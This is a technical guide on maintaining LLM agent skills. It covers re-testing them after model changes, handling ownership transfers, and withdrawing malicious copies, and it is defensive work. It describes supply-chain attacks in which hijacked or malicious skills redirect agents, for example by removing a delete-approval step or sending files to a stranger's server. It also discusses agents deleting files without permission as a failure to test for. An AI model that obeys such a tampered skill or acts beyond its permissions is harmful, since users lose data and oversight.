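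Models are retired often enough that adopters should plan for it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company that has more than a dozen products built on language models and has had to replace a retired model about every 12 months. At that rate, a skill used for three years would go through about three forced model changes. The adopter should run the tests on the old model and save its outputs well before the retirement date, because the old model can't be run afterwards for comparison with the new one.

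### The four-cell test

The obvious test runs the skill on the old model and then on the new one. A more informative design also runs both models without the skill. Here are some invented results for `invoice-archive`, as the share of test cases in which the agent archived the month's invoices correctly:

| | Without the skill | With the skill | Effect of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
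| New model | 85% | 82% | −3 points |

The old model needed the skill, but the new one does slightly better without it, so the skill may now be a candidate for removal. An adopter who looked only at the column with the skill would see a rise from 80% to 82% and miss this.

The model's score without the skill matters as much as the difference the skill makes. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) suggests that a skill can be removed if the agent solves the task both with and without it and the difference is negligible. If a new model scored 30% without the skill and 31% with it, the difference would also be negligible, but the skill should be repaired, because the model can't do the job either way. *Beyond Gain* makes this its central point and recommends basing the decision on what each model achieves unaided. In its test of that rule on a public set of tasks, removing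 the skills did no detectable harm.

For a prompt template, the "without" cells can use a plain one-sentence request for the same job.

The four cells are comparable only if everything else stays the same. That includes the harness, which is the software that runs the model, gives it tools and loads its skills. A workable procedure is:

1. Collect cases with known answers. Past months of invoices are ideal, especially those that caused trouble. Include some requests that should not trigger the skill at all.
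2. Run every case in all four cells, with the same tools and files and a fresh session each time, so that nothing carries over from one run to the next.
3. Repeat each case. Models can give different answers to the same request, so a single flip may be chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements on open models in which testing each case once missed 42% of the cases whose results had reliably changed.
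4. Score the files that the agent produced, not its account of what it did.
5. Compare the cells case by case and read the negative flips.

Whether a re-test shows a decline can depend on how strictly it is scored. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* examined one commercial model update in which instruction-following fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under loose scoring. Strict scoring is right if another program reads the agent's spreadsheet, because an extra line at the top is then a real failure, but the same line probably doesn't matter if a person reads it.

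Test results also depend on how the agent gets the skill. Many tests load the right skill for the agent instead of letting it choose. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) therefore proposes three conditions: no skill, a hand-picked skill, and automatic selection from a library. If `invoice-archive` works when the tester loads it but not under automatic selection, its description needs attention, but its instructions may be fine.

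The adopter should also try lightly revising the skill before rejecting a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* points out that a model and its prompt have to fit each other, so wording tuned for the old model puts the new one at a disadvantage. Any revised version then needs the same tests.

Authors can use an existing tool for this testing. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes one that helps people write test cases, runs them in separate sessions, and records the pass rate, time and number of tokens. It can also compare results with and without a skill by having a model judge the outputs without being told which used the skill.

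Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of skill, which should go out of date for different reasons. Some help the model do things it could not do reliably before, and a better model may make them unnecessary. Others record how a team wants something done, such as the criteria for reviewing a contract, and these remain useful as long as they match the team's practice. `invoice-archive` contains both kinds of instruction. A new model might handle duplicate rows without help, but it would still need to be given the address of the current tax codes.

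### What the benchmarks show

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, provide real results that fit the four-cell design. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, three times each, with and without expert-written skills. Two pairs of successive models used the same harness, OpenHands:

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
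| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 |

The gain from skills shrank slightly between the two Claude models, equivalent to about seven runs out of 261, which could easily be chance. It grew between the MiniMax models, where M3 did better than the older model without skills and also made more use of them. Newer models therefore do not always need skills less. Wang and colleagues likewise found that older and newer generations of models gained about equally from revisions to skills.

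The harness made a larger difference than the new Claude version. With the skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points in OpenHands and 18.2 in Claude Code, though its scores without them were almost the same in both harnesses. An adopter who changes the model and the harness together will not know which caused a result to flip.

The skills in SkillsBench raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public programming skills on ten tasks each, with four combinations of model and harness, and found that the average score rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%.

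Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their skills and tasks. SkillsBench rejected proposed tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, which raises its average gain. Han and colleagues took skills from a public marketplace and had a model write tasks to suit each one. Their result is probably closer to the gain an adopter can expect from an unselected programming skill. SkillsBench better indicates how much a good skill can help on a task that needs one.

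Han and colleagues classed four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no significant effect. With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, about five would appear significant by chance even if none had any effect, so several of the six results may be due to chance. The two largest effects are more convincing because each was in the same direction in all four combinations. One skill raised scores by 17.7 points by getting agents to use the software library that the tasks expected. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without. The other skill, a guide to a Python programming technique, lowered scores by 17.0 points.

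A skill's value depends on what the model already does. A skill for testing JavaScript programs raised the score of one combination of agent and model by 41.3 points, because without it the agent installed the necessary tools in only four of the ten tasks. The skill gave no consistent benefit to the other three combinations, which already installed the tools in nine or ten tasks. If the first agent switched to a model that installed the tools without the skill, most of the benefit would probably disappear.

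In the second case, a task specified the folder where the agent should save some files, but the skill contained a very similar template that specified a different folder. Running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent followed the template and failed 14 of 16 checks. Without the skill, it passed all 16.

In SkillsBench, skills also caused failures of this sort, lowering the pass rate on 13 of 87 tasks. The researchers read the records and found skills that imposed an unnecessarily heavy procedure or replaced a better approach that the model would have taken by default. Passages with these effects are the ones to look for when a skill starts to do harm after a model change, and deleting one may be enough to make the skill useful again.

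### How many test cases are enough

Suppose an adopter runs `invoice-archive` on 200 cases with the old model and the new one. The new model fails 12 cases that the old one passed and passes 4 that the old one failed. The other 184 results are the same. The new model therefore passes 8 fewer cases, and the pass rate falls by 4 percentage points.

The unchanged cases cannot show which model is better, so the test uses only the 16 flips. If the two models were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The question is how often 16 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4:

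```
chance of 4 or fewer heads in 16 tosses:
    (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 65,536 ≈ 0.038
in either direction:   2 × 0.038 ≈ 0.077
```

This exact two-sided p-value means that equally good models would produce a split this uneven about 7.7% of the time. The loss is not statistically significant by the usual 5% convention, but that is not evidence that the models are equal. The result is compatible with anything from no change to a loss of about 8 points.

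More cases would settle the matter. If the flips continued in the same proportions, the p-value would change as follows:

| Cases | Negative flips | Positive flips | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| 300 | 18 | 6 | 0.023 |
| 400 | 24 | 8 | 0.007 |

The p-value depends on the total number of flips as well as the net loss. In 200 cases, eight negative flips and no positive ones would also be a 4-point loss, but with a p-value of 0.008. With 30 negative and 22 positive flips, the loss would be the same, but the p-value would be about 0.33.

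Repeating each case three times makes its result more dependable, but the sample is still 200 cases, not 600, because the repeats use the same invoices and are likely to fail for the same reasons. The adopter can take the majority result for each case under the old and new models, then count the cases where the two differ.

The same reasoning applies to the 85% and 82% in the four-cell example. With 200 cases, the difference is six cases. If adding the skill had broken 14 cases and fixed 8, the p-value would be about 0.29. The adopter would have no sign that the skill helps, but could not conclude that it does harm. The skill would be a candidate for removal, but this result alone would not justify removing it.

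Few people have 400 months of invoices to test with, and when there are fewer cases, it is more useful to read the flips, the cases where the result changed, than to compute statistics on them. Twelve failures point to a particular weakness if they all involve invoices in a foreign currency, but they may be noise if they are unrelated. Ma and colleagues recommend grouping test cases by type for this reason. In one of their datasets, 90% of the negative flips were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the cases.

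### Separate tests for safety rules

If a test checks only whether the spreadsheet is correct, an agent can get full marks while ignoring step 5 of `invoice-archive` and deleting every original without asking. Even if the score included deletions, one serious breach in 200 cases would lower it by only half a percentage point.

Rules of this kind also come up rarely in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues warn that people who improve a prompt by trial and error easily overlook requirements that apply only in some situations, and requirements that models seldom break but with serious consequences when they do. When prompts left out conditional requirements, models reliably met 22.9% of them, compared with 41.1% of all unstated requirements.

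The tester therefore has to create situations that could lead the agent to delete a file. For example, the disk could be nearly full, the folder could contain two copies of an invoice, or the user could ask the agent to "tidy up when you're done". Other cases should cover actions that amount to deletion, such as overwriting a file. The agent should work on copies in an isolated folder, and the tester should check the record of file operations. The tester should also note whether the new model asks about every file separately, because a user who sees sixty questions may start approving them unread.

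A clean result means less than it seems to. Suppose that the agent asks first in all 60 checks. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which 60 clean checks in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − rate)^60 = 0.05
rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049
```

The agent could still be deleting files without permission in up to about 4.9% of such situations. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass all 60 checks more than half the time. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean checks:

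| Checks without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that the checks are independent and resemble real use. Sixty runs of one request would mostly show how the agent responds to that request.

A single failure, however, is enough to act on. If the agent has deleted an original without asking, the adopter need not wait for a significant p-value, because the damage could be permanent. Since no practical number of tests can rule out rare failures, the adopter should not rely on the sentence in step 5 alone. If the harness can require approval for deletions, or the agent can work without permission to delete, the rule will hold even when the model does not follow it.

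When a skill is no longer needed, it makes sense to keep its safety rules somewhere in the agent's instructions, since they are short. The new model may ask before deleting files even without step 5, but asking would then be an unstated default. Yang and colleagues found that unstated defaults were about twice as likely to suffer a large drop at the next update.

### When to test again

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend re-evaluating prompts at every model change. That is sound advice, but some changes affect an agent's behaviour without any change to the model. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger that should oblige providers to disclose or re-evaluate an update: a marked change in what the model can do, a measurable drift in its responses to a fixed set of prompts, and a change to a component around it, such as a filter or the provider's own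 standing instructions. An adopter can use a similar list:

- The provider announces a new version, moves an alias or sets a retirement date. Run the four-cell test and the safety checks before switching.
- The harness changes, or the agent moves to another hosting service. Run the same tests, because either can alter the results with the same model.
- Somebody edits the skill or the agent's general instructions. Test the skill on the current model, and repeat all the safety checks even if the edit seems unrelated to them.
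- Somebody installs another skill with a similar description. Check that the agent still picks the right one.
- The responses to a small fixed set of cases change for no known reason. This is the only trigger that can reveal an unannounced update.

For the last of these, it may be enough to run the same ten or twenty cases every week, with the same wording and files. These cases are meant to show a sudden change in format or behaviour, after which the adopter can run the full tests. They are too few to measure a loss of a few points.

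If the new model fails, the adopter can revise the skill or stay on the old snapshot until its retirement date. The skill also needs re-testing if the adopter returns to an older model. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of judgements with the direct prompt, while moving back lost 21.8%.

For a proofreading checklist, it is enough to run five familiar documents through the new model, with and without the checklist, and read the results. For `invoice-archive`, the safety checks should come first, and the agent should not use the new model on real invoices until those checks pass.

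## Keeping control of a skill when its owner leaves

If the author of `invoice-archive` has gone, the adopter has to do every repair and re-test. What the adopter should do next depends on who now controls the skill's address. If the author has only stopped answering, the skill gets no more corrections, but no one else can publish under the author's name. If the author has handed the skill to someone else, that person decides what adopters receive. If the author has given up or lost the account, a stranger may be able to claim the address and publish anything there.

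An adopter can easily miss a change of owner because the agent's permissions stay the same. Li and colleagues point out that a user approves a skill once and the approval then persists. A new owner therefore inherits whatever access the adopter gave the old one.

### When the owner stops answering

An owner going silent is the least dangerous of these situations in the short run, because the files stay as they were. The main risk is that they become outdated. *Small World with High Risks* (2019), a study of npm, warned that some abandoned packages might never get fixes because npm has no mechanism for forking (starting an independently maintained copy). Skills are easier to fork, since the adopter already has the whole text and can edit it, but it is hard to let other adopters know that a repaired copy exists.

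A dormant account can also become active again under someone else's control. *skills registry threat models* (2026), which compares skill registries with package registries, finds that registries mostly do not tell users when a long-dormant account publishes a release or when a skill's maintainers change. An unexpected release after a year of inactivity deserves a closer look than a routine one, starting with who made it.

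### When somebody else takes over

A well-known handover that went wrong involved `event-stream`, a popular npm package. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had not used it for years. In 2018 a stranger using the account name right9ctrl offered to maintain it, and Tarr agreed. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the new maintainer added another package as a dependency on 9 September. Hidden code targeting Copay, an app for storing bitcoin, later appeared in that package. The code stole the keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash, and had no effect in other programs.

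npm's security team learned of the problem on 26 November, 78 days after the new maintainer added the dependency. *stamping on eventstream* recounts that the attack came to light only because the malicious code called an outdated cryptographic function and somebody noticed. Tarr could not repair the package, having lost the right to publish it, so npm removed the release and took ownership itself.

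More careful vetting might not have helped, because an attacker willing to do real work can build the same record as an honest volunteer. According to CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*, right9ctrl made a series of useful contributions before the handover.

The attack would be simpler with a skill. The `event-stream` attacker had to encrypt the harmful code to hide it, but a new owner of `invoice-archive` could do serious damage by deleting step 5 or changing the web address in step 3.

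### When the owner loses an account

Most registries let people reset a forgotten password by email. If the owner's email address uses a private domain and the owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy the domain, receive the reset message and take over the account. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) looked for npm maintainers exposed in this way. The researchers collected about 93,000 domains from maintainers' addresses and asked a domain seller which ones were available. The automatic search returned 5,346, and the researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed that 2,818 were really for sale.

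The maintainers behind those domains controlled 8,494 packages. Some of the packages were probably safe, because a second login step, such as a code from a phone, blocks the attack. The hand check could also have missed cases, since it covered only the domains the automatic search returned.

PyPI has since closed much of this route. In 2024 it began requiring a second login step from everyone who publishes packages, according to *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026). In 2025 it started checking daily for expired domains, and it no longer sends password resets to addresses on them. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that this affected more than 1,800 addresses between early June and mid-August.

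Checking ownership only once, when a publisher joins, is not enough. On Maven Central, publishers prove they own a domain and then use it in their packages' names. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) found 4,053 of these names whose domains had lapsed on a known date, and new versions later appeared under 547 of them (13.5%). Somebody had since re-registered 290 of those 547 domains, and new versions appeared under 214 of those names after the re-registration. The study did not confirm any attacks, and some of the original developers may have kept publishing after letting their domains lapse.

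Control of a skill usually depends on a GitHub account, and ClawHub also uses GitHub for logins. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's programming interface revealed the email address behind each owner's GitHub account, which GitHub profiles do not show by default. An attacker could search these addresses for domains whose registration has lapsed. None of these studies counted how many skill authors are at risk.

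### Addresses that a stranger can claim

GitHub accounts have another weakness, because the account name is part of each skill's address. If the owner of `example-org/office-skills` renames the account to `example-tools`, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but the name `example-org` becomes free for anyone to register. If a stranger registers it and creates a repository called `office-skills`, the old address leads to the stranger's files. New adopters who follow the old address from a catalogue will then get those files, and some existing adopters' update commands may fetch them too. A stranger can claim the address in the same way if the owner deletes the account.

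GitHub prevents some of this by retiring the names of repositories that people have downloaded often enough. To find skills that this protection missed, Holzbauer and colleagues registered vacant account names and entered each old repository's name in GitHub's creation form without submitting it. That revealed whether GitHub would accept the name, and it left existing redirects working. They found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven claimable repositories:

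| Index | Skills | Claimable repositories | Most stars on one repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | 77 | 5 | 48 |
| SkillsDirectory | 44 | 2 | 159 |

Download figures were available only for skills.sh, where the median exposed skill had 25 downloads and the most downloaded had 2,032. Most of these skills were obscure, as expected, since GitHub retires popular names, but an attacker could still have reached many computers through one abandoned address.

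The true number is almost certainly higher than 121. Nobody can automate the registration of GitHub accounts, so the researchers checked only repositories with five or more stars. In their sample of repositories containing skills that scanners had flagged, 43.4% had no stars, and a random comparison group had similar characteristics. Still, seven is small compared with the 9,431 repositories that skills.sh referenced, so the weakness is probably rare, though serious.

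Holzbauer and colleagues kept the vacant account names registered so that nobody else could use them. They also notified the affected platforms and recommended distributing skill files directly, as ClawHub does. They report no reply from the platforms.

MCP server registries have the same problem. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that a stranger could register 111 of the accounts behind broken links on the registry mcp.so.

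### Listings that lead nowhere

Far more listings are broken. Of the 112,631 entries on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, Holzbauer and colleagues could no longer find 21,800 (about 19%) in the listed repositories. Many authors had reorganised their folders, which broke the listed paths. A stranger can't exploit a broken path while the author still controls the repository, but an adopter can't tell whether the author moved the skill, renamed it or withdrew it.

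Authors also have a reason to leave old listings alone, because skills.sh ranks skills by installations and moving a skill to another repository can reset its count. On Vercel's forum, Juan Antonio hesitated for this reason to rename a repository with 12,000 installations. Bekr (2026), in *Will migrating Agent Skills to a new repository on skills.sh reset install stats?*, asked about moving several skills belonging to the company Apify. Andrew Qu offered to combine the counts "as a one time favor". Nine days later the ranking had not changed, and Bekr was reluctant to remove the old copies.

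Other authors could not correct their listings. vnguyen-5353 (2026) found no way to update the listing of a skill that had stopped working. In *Why is a deleted skill still listed on skills.sh and new ones not showing in search?*, an author reports that a renamed skill's old page was still online while its replacement did not appear in searches. Authors can now request a correction, removal or redirect through a pull request to Vercel's public repository, according to skills.sh's *Contact* page.

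### What the main registries do now

OpenClaw's *CLI* documentation describes how owners transfer, rename and delete skills on ClawHub. skills.sh leaves most of this to GitHub.

| | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another person | The recipient has to accept it | Takes place on GitHub |
| Old name after a rename | Redirects to the new name | GitHub redirects it unless someone claims it |
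| Name after the owner deletes the skill | Reserved for 30 days | Depends on GitHub |
| Claiming a name from an absent owner | Staff review | No process listed |

ClawHub's 30-day reservation is a weak point. *skills registry threat models* argues that a fixed period lets an attacker predict exactly when a name will become available, and that package registries have learned from past incidents to retire deleted names permanently. ClawHub's install command uses the form `@owner/name`, so adopters who check the whole address should notice a different owner.

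A transfer may be harder to notice because the record can stay intact. Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, a copy of ClawHub's staff guide, says that a plugin package keeps its statistics, releases and history when staff transfer it. The new owner therefore starts with the old owner's reputation.

The skills.sh installer has become safer, judging by Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In September it began letting users install a skill at a chosen commit. Since version 1.8.0, released on 10 November, it has followed renamed repositories to their current addresses, and version 1.9.0 added the installed commit to the lock file. An adopter who installs a skill soon after a rename should therefore have the right address on record. These changes can't protect someone who first installs the skill after a stranger has claimed the old name. They also don't help if the owner deleted the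 account, because that leaves no redirect to follow. GitHub's `gh skill` also finds skills by owner and repository, so it relies on the same account names.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies stored by the registry | The author's repository disappears or changes hands | The registry has to store every version and withdraw bad ones |
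| Retired account names | A stranger claims a vacant address | Honest newcomers can't reuse the name |
| A second owner | One owner leaves or loses access | Attackers have another account to target |
| Stronger publisher login | A stranger breaks into the account | No protection against a voluntary handover |
| A waiting period after a transfer | A new owner publishes something malicious | Honest owners' fixes arrive late |
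| Notice to adopters of a transfer | Adopters trust someone they have never heard of | People may ignore frequent notices |

Stored copies are the most direct defense against repository hijacking, but they give the registry more power to cause disruption. npm's *Incident report* (2018) describes how npm mistakenly removed one user and blocked all 102 of that user's packages, which broke many other people's installations. Banning a ClawHub user likewise hides every skill the user owns, according to ClawHub's staff guide. Stored copies also don't stop someone who has taken over the owner's account from publishing a new version.

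The second owner has to be someone the author would trust with the whole skill. According to *skills registry threat models*, registries rarely separate roles, so anyone who can publish a skill can usually also change its settings and add more maintainers.

ClawHub offers a login method for plugins in which GitHub confirms that a release came from a particular repository, so there is no long-lived password to steal. The method does not yet cover skills. OpenClaw's *Publishing* explains how to set it up.

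Some package managers now wait 24 to 72 hours before installing a new release. That delay would not have stopped the `event-stream` attack, which went unreported for weeks. Telling adopters about the new maintainer would have had a better chance, because at least some of them might have read the next release closely. Such notices also cost little to send. The 470 npm developers who answered Zahan and colleagues' survey wanted to hear about warning signs before using a package. For registries that cannot afford to store every file, permanently retiring names and notifying adopters of transfers seem to offer the most protection for the money.

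### Taking over an abandoned name

PEP 541 sets PyPI's rules for giving an abandoned project's name to a new maintainer. PyPI's staff try to reach the owner at least three times over six weeks. They treat the project as abandoned only if they get no answer, the project has had no release for twelve months, and the owner shows no activity on its home page. The applicant must also have tried to contact the owner and improved the project in a fork, and must explain why publishing the fork under a new name would not be good enough. npm's early dispute rules only required the applicant to write to the owner, copy in npm's staff and wait a few weeks for the staff to settle the matter.

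ClawHub reviews claims to names whose owners are deleted, inactive or unreachable. According to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, claimants should provide public evidence, such as a project's history on GitHub or official documentation that uses the name. Staff may transfer the name, rename or hide the existing skill, add a redirect, or refuse the claim. The process is more useful to a company that finds its own name taken than to a volunteer who wants to keep `invoice-archive` going, because the volunteer had no earlier right to the name.

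PEP 541's twelve-month test would misjudge finished skills, so an unanswered report of a confirmed fault would be better evidence that a skill has been abandoned. But transferring any name carries the risk seen with `event-stream`, because everyone with automatic updates starts receiving the new owner's text without choosing to. A fork under a new name lets each adopter decide whether to switch. Registries should therefore prefer forks and transfer a name only when the old name itself misleads people.

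### A handover procedure for authors

1. Consider keeping the skill. If no trusted successor is available, archiving the repository and stating in the README that maintenance has ended is safer than giving it to a stranger.
2. Let a possible successor propose changes for a few months while the author continues to review and publish them.
3. Move the skill to an organisation account with two owners who both use a second login step. On ClawHub, use the transfer command instead of publishing a duplicate. On skills.sh, request a redirect from the old listing.
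4. Keep the old account name. An author who has already renamed the account can register the old name again and leave it empty, as Holzbauer and colleagues did, so that the redirects keep working.
5. Hand over the test cases, the list of known faults and any web domains that the skill's instructions mention. If the author plans to let a domain lapse, remove it from the skill first. Cancel the old publishing tokens.
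6. Announce the new owner, the date, and the commit and content hash of the last version the author released. The new owner's first release should contain no other changes, so that adopters can examine the transfer separately.

### What volunteers owe

A volunteer might reasonably object to this list. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Dominic Tarr (2018) explains that the package began as a way to learn and have fun, and that an author gets "literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". Sharing publishing rights had long been common among npm developers, and right9ctrl seemed to be offering help. Tarr argues that people who depend on a package should either pay its maintainers or help maintain it.

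A commenter on the statement replied that people sometimes have social responsibilities they did not ask for, whatever a software licence says. This is convincing for narrow duties, such as not handing a skill that adopters trust to someone the owner knows is dangerous, but much less so as a reason to spend years correcting a free text file. ClawHub authors would get little in return for that work, because the terms require them to let anyone use, change and redistribute their skills without credit, and the registry does not support paid skills.

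Volunteers therefore owe no maintenance, and an author who only posts a notice has done enough. The notice takes a minute to write, and Miller and colleagues' npm study suggests that more adopters will act if there is one. Supervising a handover is generous, but nobody should count on it.

### A procedure for adopters

Adopters need a plan that works without the author's help:

1. **Freeze.** Pin the skill to the version already reviewed and turn off automatic updates. ClawHub's `pin` command can record the reason, which will help whoever looks at the skill next. Save a full copy of the skill and of any other skills it uses.

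2. **Assess.** Open the recorded address and check whether it redirects or shows a different owner. Then look for the commit in the lock record. If it is missing from the repository's history, a stranger may have recreated the repository, so do not install anything from it. Finding the commit proves little, because anyone with a copy can upload the old history. If the owner seems to be the same, open an issue and try one other way of reaching them. Two weeks is a reasonable wait for a reply, but urgent faults need a local repair or a pause in use straight away.

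3. **Fork**, if the skill is still useful and somebody will look after it. Check the licence first. ClawHub's terms allow forks, but as Zahan and colleagues note, authors who publish code without a licence keep their rights to it. Give the fork a new name in both the folder and the front matter, so that it is not confused with later releases of the original. Credit the author, replace any web addresses that the author controlled, and post a link in the old repository's issues so that other adopters can share the work.

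4. **Replace**, if the skill is too large to maintain or a better one exists. The replacement needs the same checks as any new skill.

`invoice-archive` is short, so forking it takes little work if its licence allows that. The adopter should first check whether the current model still needs the skill. A skill like `windows-95-web-designer` is much less suitable for forking, because its new maintainer would also have to monitor its very large set of dependencies.

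## Retiring a skill and withdrawing its copies

When an adopter forks or replaces `invoice-archive`, the old version stays in the registry and on other people's computers. That may not matter if the skill is only slightly outdated. But if it installs a package that lets a malicious invoice run commands, somebody should try to stop people from using it. A registry can stop offering a file within minutes, but most adopters already have their own copy, often with no link to the source.

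### Five ways to withdraw a skill

Deprecating a skill means marking it as outdated while leaving it available. Yanking withdraws a single version from new users, but people who pinned that version can still get it. Quarantine blocks downloads while someone investigates, and deletion removes the files permanently. With remote disabling, the agent checks a list of withdrawn skills and does not load any skill on it.

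| Measure | New users | Users who pinned the version | Copies already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecate | Can install it, with a warning | Can download it again, with a warning | Keep working |
| Yank | Get another version | Can download it again | Keep working |
| Quarantine | Cannot install it for now | Cannot download it for now | Keep working |
| Delete | Cannot install it | Cannot download it | Keep working |
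| Remotely disable | Cannot use it | Cannot use it | Stop working if the agent recognises them |

The third column matters when an adopter rebuilds a setup from a lock record, for instance on a new computer.

### What package registries learned from left-pad

In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from npm after a dispute over the name of one of them. The removed packages included `left-pad`, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Large projects such as Babel, a widely used JavaScript tool, depended on it indirectly, and soon hundreds of installations were failing every minute. Another programmer published an identical replacement within about ten minutes, but it had a new version number, so projects that required exactly version 0.0.3 still failed. npm ended the disruption after about two and a half hours by restoring the deleted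 version.

npm now restricts deletion. Authors can remove a package in its first 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Nobody can reuse a deleted version's number for different files. In other cases npm recommends deprecation, which shows a warning during installation.

PyPI has offered yanking since 2020, under a rule called PEP 592. Installers skip a yanked version unless the user asks for exactly that one, and the author can give a reason. Yanking suits an honest mistake, such as a release that fails on some computers, but it is a poor response to malware because anyone who pinned the malicious version can still download it.

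PEP 792, from 2025, added status markers that installers can read and that apply to whole projects. An archived project accepts no new releases but keeps its files available. A deprecated project is obsolete, and another may have replaced it. A quarantined project allows neither uploads nor downloads.

A deletion like Koçulu's would probably disrupt fewer people if it were of a skill, because installed skills keep working without the registry. This also means that deleting a dangerous skill protects fewer people.

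### What skill registries do now

ClawHub has most of these measures. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, staff can hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a skill's listing, and nobody should then install the skill until its owner resolves the problem or staff restore it. Revoking a version removes it permanently and makes a safe earlier or later version the current one, according to the copy of ClawHub's staff guide on Tessl. If no usable version remains, the skill stays hidden. To delete a whole skill, staff have to name its owner, do a trial run and enter the confirmation code from that run.

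ClawHub has used these powers against malware. Unit 42 reports that the malicious skills from the early 2026 campaigns are either gone from the registry or labeled as malware.

A registry's withdrawal measures act on its own listings and downloads. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* describes commands that verify and update skills installed from ClawHub, but they help only adopters who run them. By default, ClawHub's updater does not replace a skill whose files match no published version. This protects local edits but can leave a withdrawn skill in place.

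Skills with unintentional flaws get less attention than malicious ones. ClawHub asks people to report a flaw in a skill's code to the skill's publisher, because the registry doesn't maintain or repair other people's skills. Li and colleagues confirmed that 381 ClawHub skills had a reachable package flaw, exploitable code or a leaked secret. Six months after the researchers collected the files, 83% of these skills were still listed, and together they had 529,181 downloads. Some authors may have fixed their skills by then, and automatic copying inflates download counts. Li and colleagues recommend that registries publish advisories for the flawed skills that remain, which would be especially useful where the publisher has stopped answering.

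An index such as skills.sh can remove a skill's listing, but the files stay in the author's repository, where people can still install them by address.

### Copies that outlive the original

A registry can do little about a malicious skill once it has spread. Jia and colleagues found copies of `clawhub1` and a similar malicious skill, `clawbhub`, in an unrelated GitHub repository, `elsamultiskillagent`. The copies were still there on 6 June, months after Koi's report. Action against the account first reported, or its listings, could not affect them. Other skills in the repository could also lead an agent to the copies if they used the same collection. Jia and colleagues reported the copies to the developers.

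References can also remain after a withdrawal. The same researchers found a skill that still pointed to `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server that the security company Snyk had exposed as malicious. Other skills in that repository used the skill, so they inherited the reference without naming the server.

Copies also accumulate within a single registry. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of near-duplicates among the 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. They grouped skills whose instructions and scripts scored at least 0.85 out of 1 on MinHash, which estimates how much two sets of text fragments overlap. Two researchers checked 100 groups and judged 97% to be genuine duplicates. About a fifth of the groups involved more than one author.

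Each group has at least two members, so the groups cover at least 5,076 skills, or 10% of the registry. If a registry warned only the author of one flawed copy, it would miss the other authors in the fifth of the groups that have more than one. Li and colleagues suggest linking near-duplicates so that one fix or alert covers the whole group. Linking would not help with copies in private projects, which no registry can search.

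### Why searching for copies is difficult

A registry can look for exact copies by their hash or for similar ones by their text. Suppose a withdrawn skill has 20 different lines, one of which sends the user's files to a stranger's server. A simple similarity score compares the lines in two skills:

```
similarity = lines found in both / different lines found in either
```

Here is how four copies would compare with the withdrawn skill:

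| Copy | Same hash? | Similarity | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Yes | 20/20 = 1.00 | Yes |
| New author's name on one line | No | 19/21 = 0.90 | Yes |
| Harmful line deleted | No | 19/20 = 0.95 | No |
| Harmful line pasted into a different 19-line skill | No | 1/39 = 0.03 | Yes |

The hash finds only the unchanged copy. A similarity search with a threshold of 0.85 also finds the copy with a new author's name, but it wrongly flags the one that somebody has made safe. The safe copy scores higher than the dangerous one, so any threshold low enough to flag the dangerous copy also flags the safe one. The search also misses the last skill, which contains the harmful line but little else from the original.

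The 97% figure from ClawHub has the same limitation. It shows that MinHash finds real duplicates, but a duplicate may not have the flaw that led to the withdrawal.

A third search can look for the harmful part of the skill, such as the address of the stranger's server. This works well when attackers reuse their code. Unit 42 describes one publisher that put identical malicious code into most of its skills. But the address could also appear in a skill that warns people about the attack, so it is reasonable to block exact copies of a confirmed malicious skill automatically, but a person should read the other matches before those are blocked.

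### A withdrawal notice

Since nobody can find every copy, the people who hold them need enough information to recognise theirs. Here is a notice for the versions of `invoice-archive` that install the flawed `sheetread`, with invented values:

```
notice: 2026-014
issued: 2026-12-03
issuer: example-org, owner of the skill
skill: example-org/office-skills, skills/invoice-archive
affected_versions: 1.0, 1.1, 1.2
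affected_sha256: 5e07c1..., a94f20..., 9b1d07...
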